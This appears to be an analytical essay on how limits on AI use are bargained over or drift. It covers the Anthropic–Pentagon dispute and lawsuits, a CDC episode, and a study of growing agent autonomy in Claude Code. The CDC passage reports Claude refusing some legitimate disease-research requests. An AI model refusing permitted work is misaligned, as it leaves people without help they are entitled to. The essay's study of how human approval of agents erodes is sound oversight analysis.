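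In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the law hadn't caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged drafts for three months.

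On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second that national security depended on the company. Amodei refused. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

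On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

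### Two courts and two statutes

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August the California court struck down the designation made under the first law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The court found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and wanted to make an example of the company.

In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. This law covers risks from "any person", and the majority held that it doesn't require hostile intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports the majority's finding that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, prompted the designation. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C.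 Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

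Meanwhile, the Pentagon was replacing Claude. Constantin's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September and planned to move the rest by October. Michael said in a CNBC interview on 20 November that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

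Other parts of the government wanted more of Anthropic's technology. By 1 December, approved cybersecurity teams across the US public sector could use Claude Mythos 5.2 through a government cloud service, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

### Why the bargaining broke down

The Pentagon had a good alternative to a deal with Anthropic. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the time Anthropic's talks collapsed.

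Anthropic's fallback was harder to judge in February. Its Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million, but it told the appeals court that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company was ultimately able to bear the loss. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that it raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, more than 400 times the agreement's maximum value.

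Nash's bargaining solution assumes that two sides will reach any deal that leaves both better off, so it doesn't explain why these two failed to agree. Michael's email suggests that such a deal was close. Public statements may have got in the way, since backing down after making them would have embarrassed either side. The Pentagon may also have gained from the breakdown, because punishing one developer severely would make the next less likely to refuse.

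The wording of the limits was probably not the main obstacle. WFMD reports that a Pentagon spokesman said in February the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI's full contracts would show whether its limits are as strict as Anthropic's.

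The two sides seem to have disagreed more about who would decide. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time to ask for exceptions. A government lawyer called this kind of control "an operational veto", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the company did not want to second-guess military operations. More tests of Claude could have helped settle whether it was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but not who should make the final decision.

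The outcome only partly fits the bargaining view. Anthropic traded away most of its restrictions but kept the two it cared about most, even though doing so harmed it considerably. Those two also protected outsiders, and under the bargaining view a developer would give up such protections first. Anthropic may have kept them on principle, or because its staff and other customers would have objected to dropping them.

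The case could still weaken later commitments. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government might now use the second law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. If the ruling stands, a developer that refuses a Pentagon demand risks losing the Pentagon's contractors as customers too.

### Permissions that grow without a dispute

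A smaller episode from 2025 fits the incremental view better. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the CDC and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's work. The change may well have been justified, since disease researchers have good reasons to ask questions that would be worrying coming from most people. Nobody fought over it, and outsiders might never have heard of it if the government hadn't later cited the refusals in court as evidence against Anthropic.

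In February 2026, Anthropic published "Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice", a study of how people widen an agent's permissions. The company analysed usage data from Claude Code, its programming agent, which normally asks the user to approve its actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. This growth was smooth across new model releases, so better models probably weren't the only cause.

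But experienced users were still paying attention. They interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, which can be a sensible way to supervise an agent that is usually right. Experienced users may also have been more trusting from the start, since people who disliked the tool would have stopped using it.

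The study covers individual users of one company's product, so it is weak evidence of how organisations approve agents. A security department might set limits that its programmers can't change. To learn how those limits develop, researchers would need records of firms' permission settings over time and the reasons staff gave for each change.

Human approval is probably the limit most likely to loosen gradually, because it takes up people's time. According to unwire.hk, members of an Anthropic pilot programme reported at least 129,000 confirmed software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, though nobody has published how serious they were or how many the members fixed. People who know the system still have to confirm each flaw and approve the repair, and Anthropic expects this to become the bottleneck.

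Booz Allen, a consulting firm and one of the participants, said that a single analyst had used Mythos Preview to review 138 code repositories in 12 days. A review of that size used to take a larger team several months. This saves time, but an analyst who reviews more than 11 repositories a day has to trust the model to show them where to look. By Rasmussen's account, staff with too much to check will tend to approve repairs faster, while the written rule that a person approves every repair would stay the same.

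### How far the evidence goes

The Pentagon case supports the prediction that customers bargain over a developer's limits, but also shows that a developer can refuse. The Bing test is weaker evidence for either view, because nobody outside Microsoft knows whether its staff overlooked the review or chose to skip it. The CDC episode and the Claude Code study suggest that permissions also grow without bargaining.

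Microsoft and the Pentagon are also unusual deployers. An ordinary company can't demand new terms from Anthropic or ignore a safety board that it shares with OpenAI. It mostly accepts the developer's terms and adjusts its own settings, so the incremental view may describe most deployers better. Although the best-documented case is a bargain, gradual changes leave fewer records.

A deployer could guard against drift by making an agent's permissions expire, say every six months. Staff would then have to justify the whole set again, including permissions their predecessors added, and compare it with what the company first approved.
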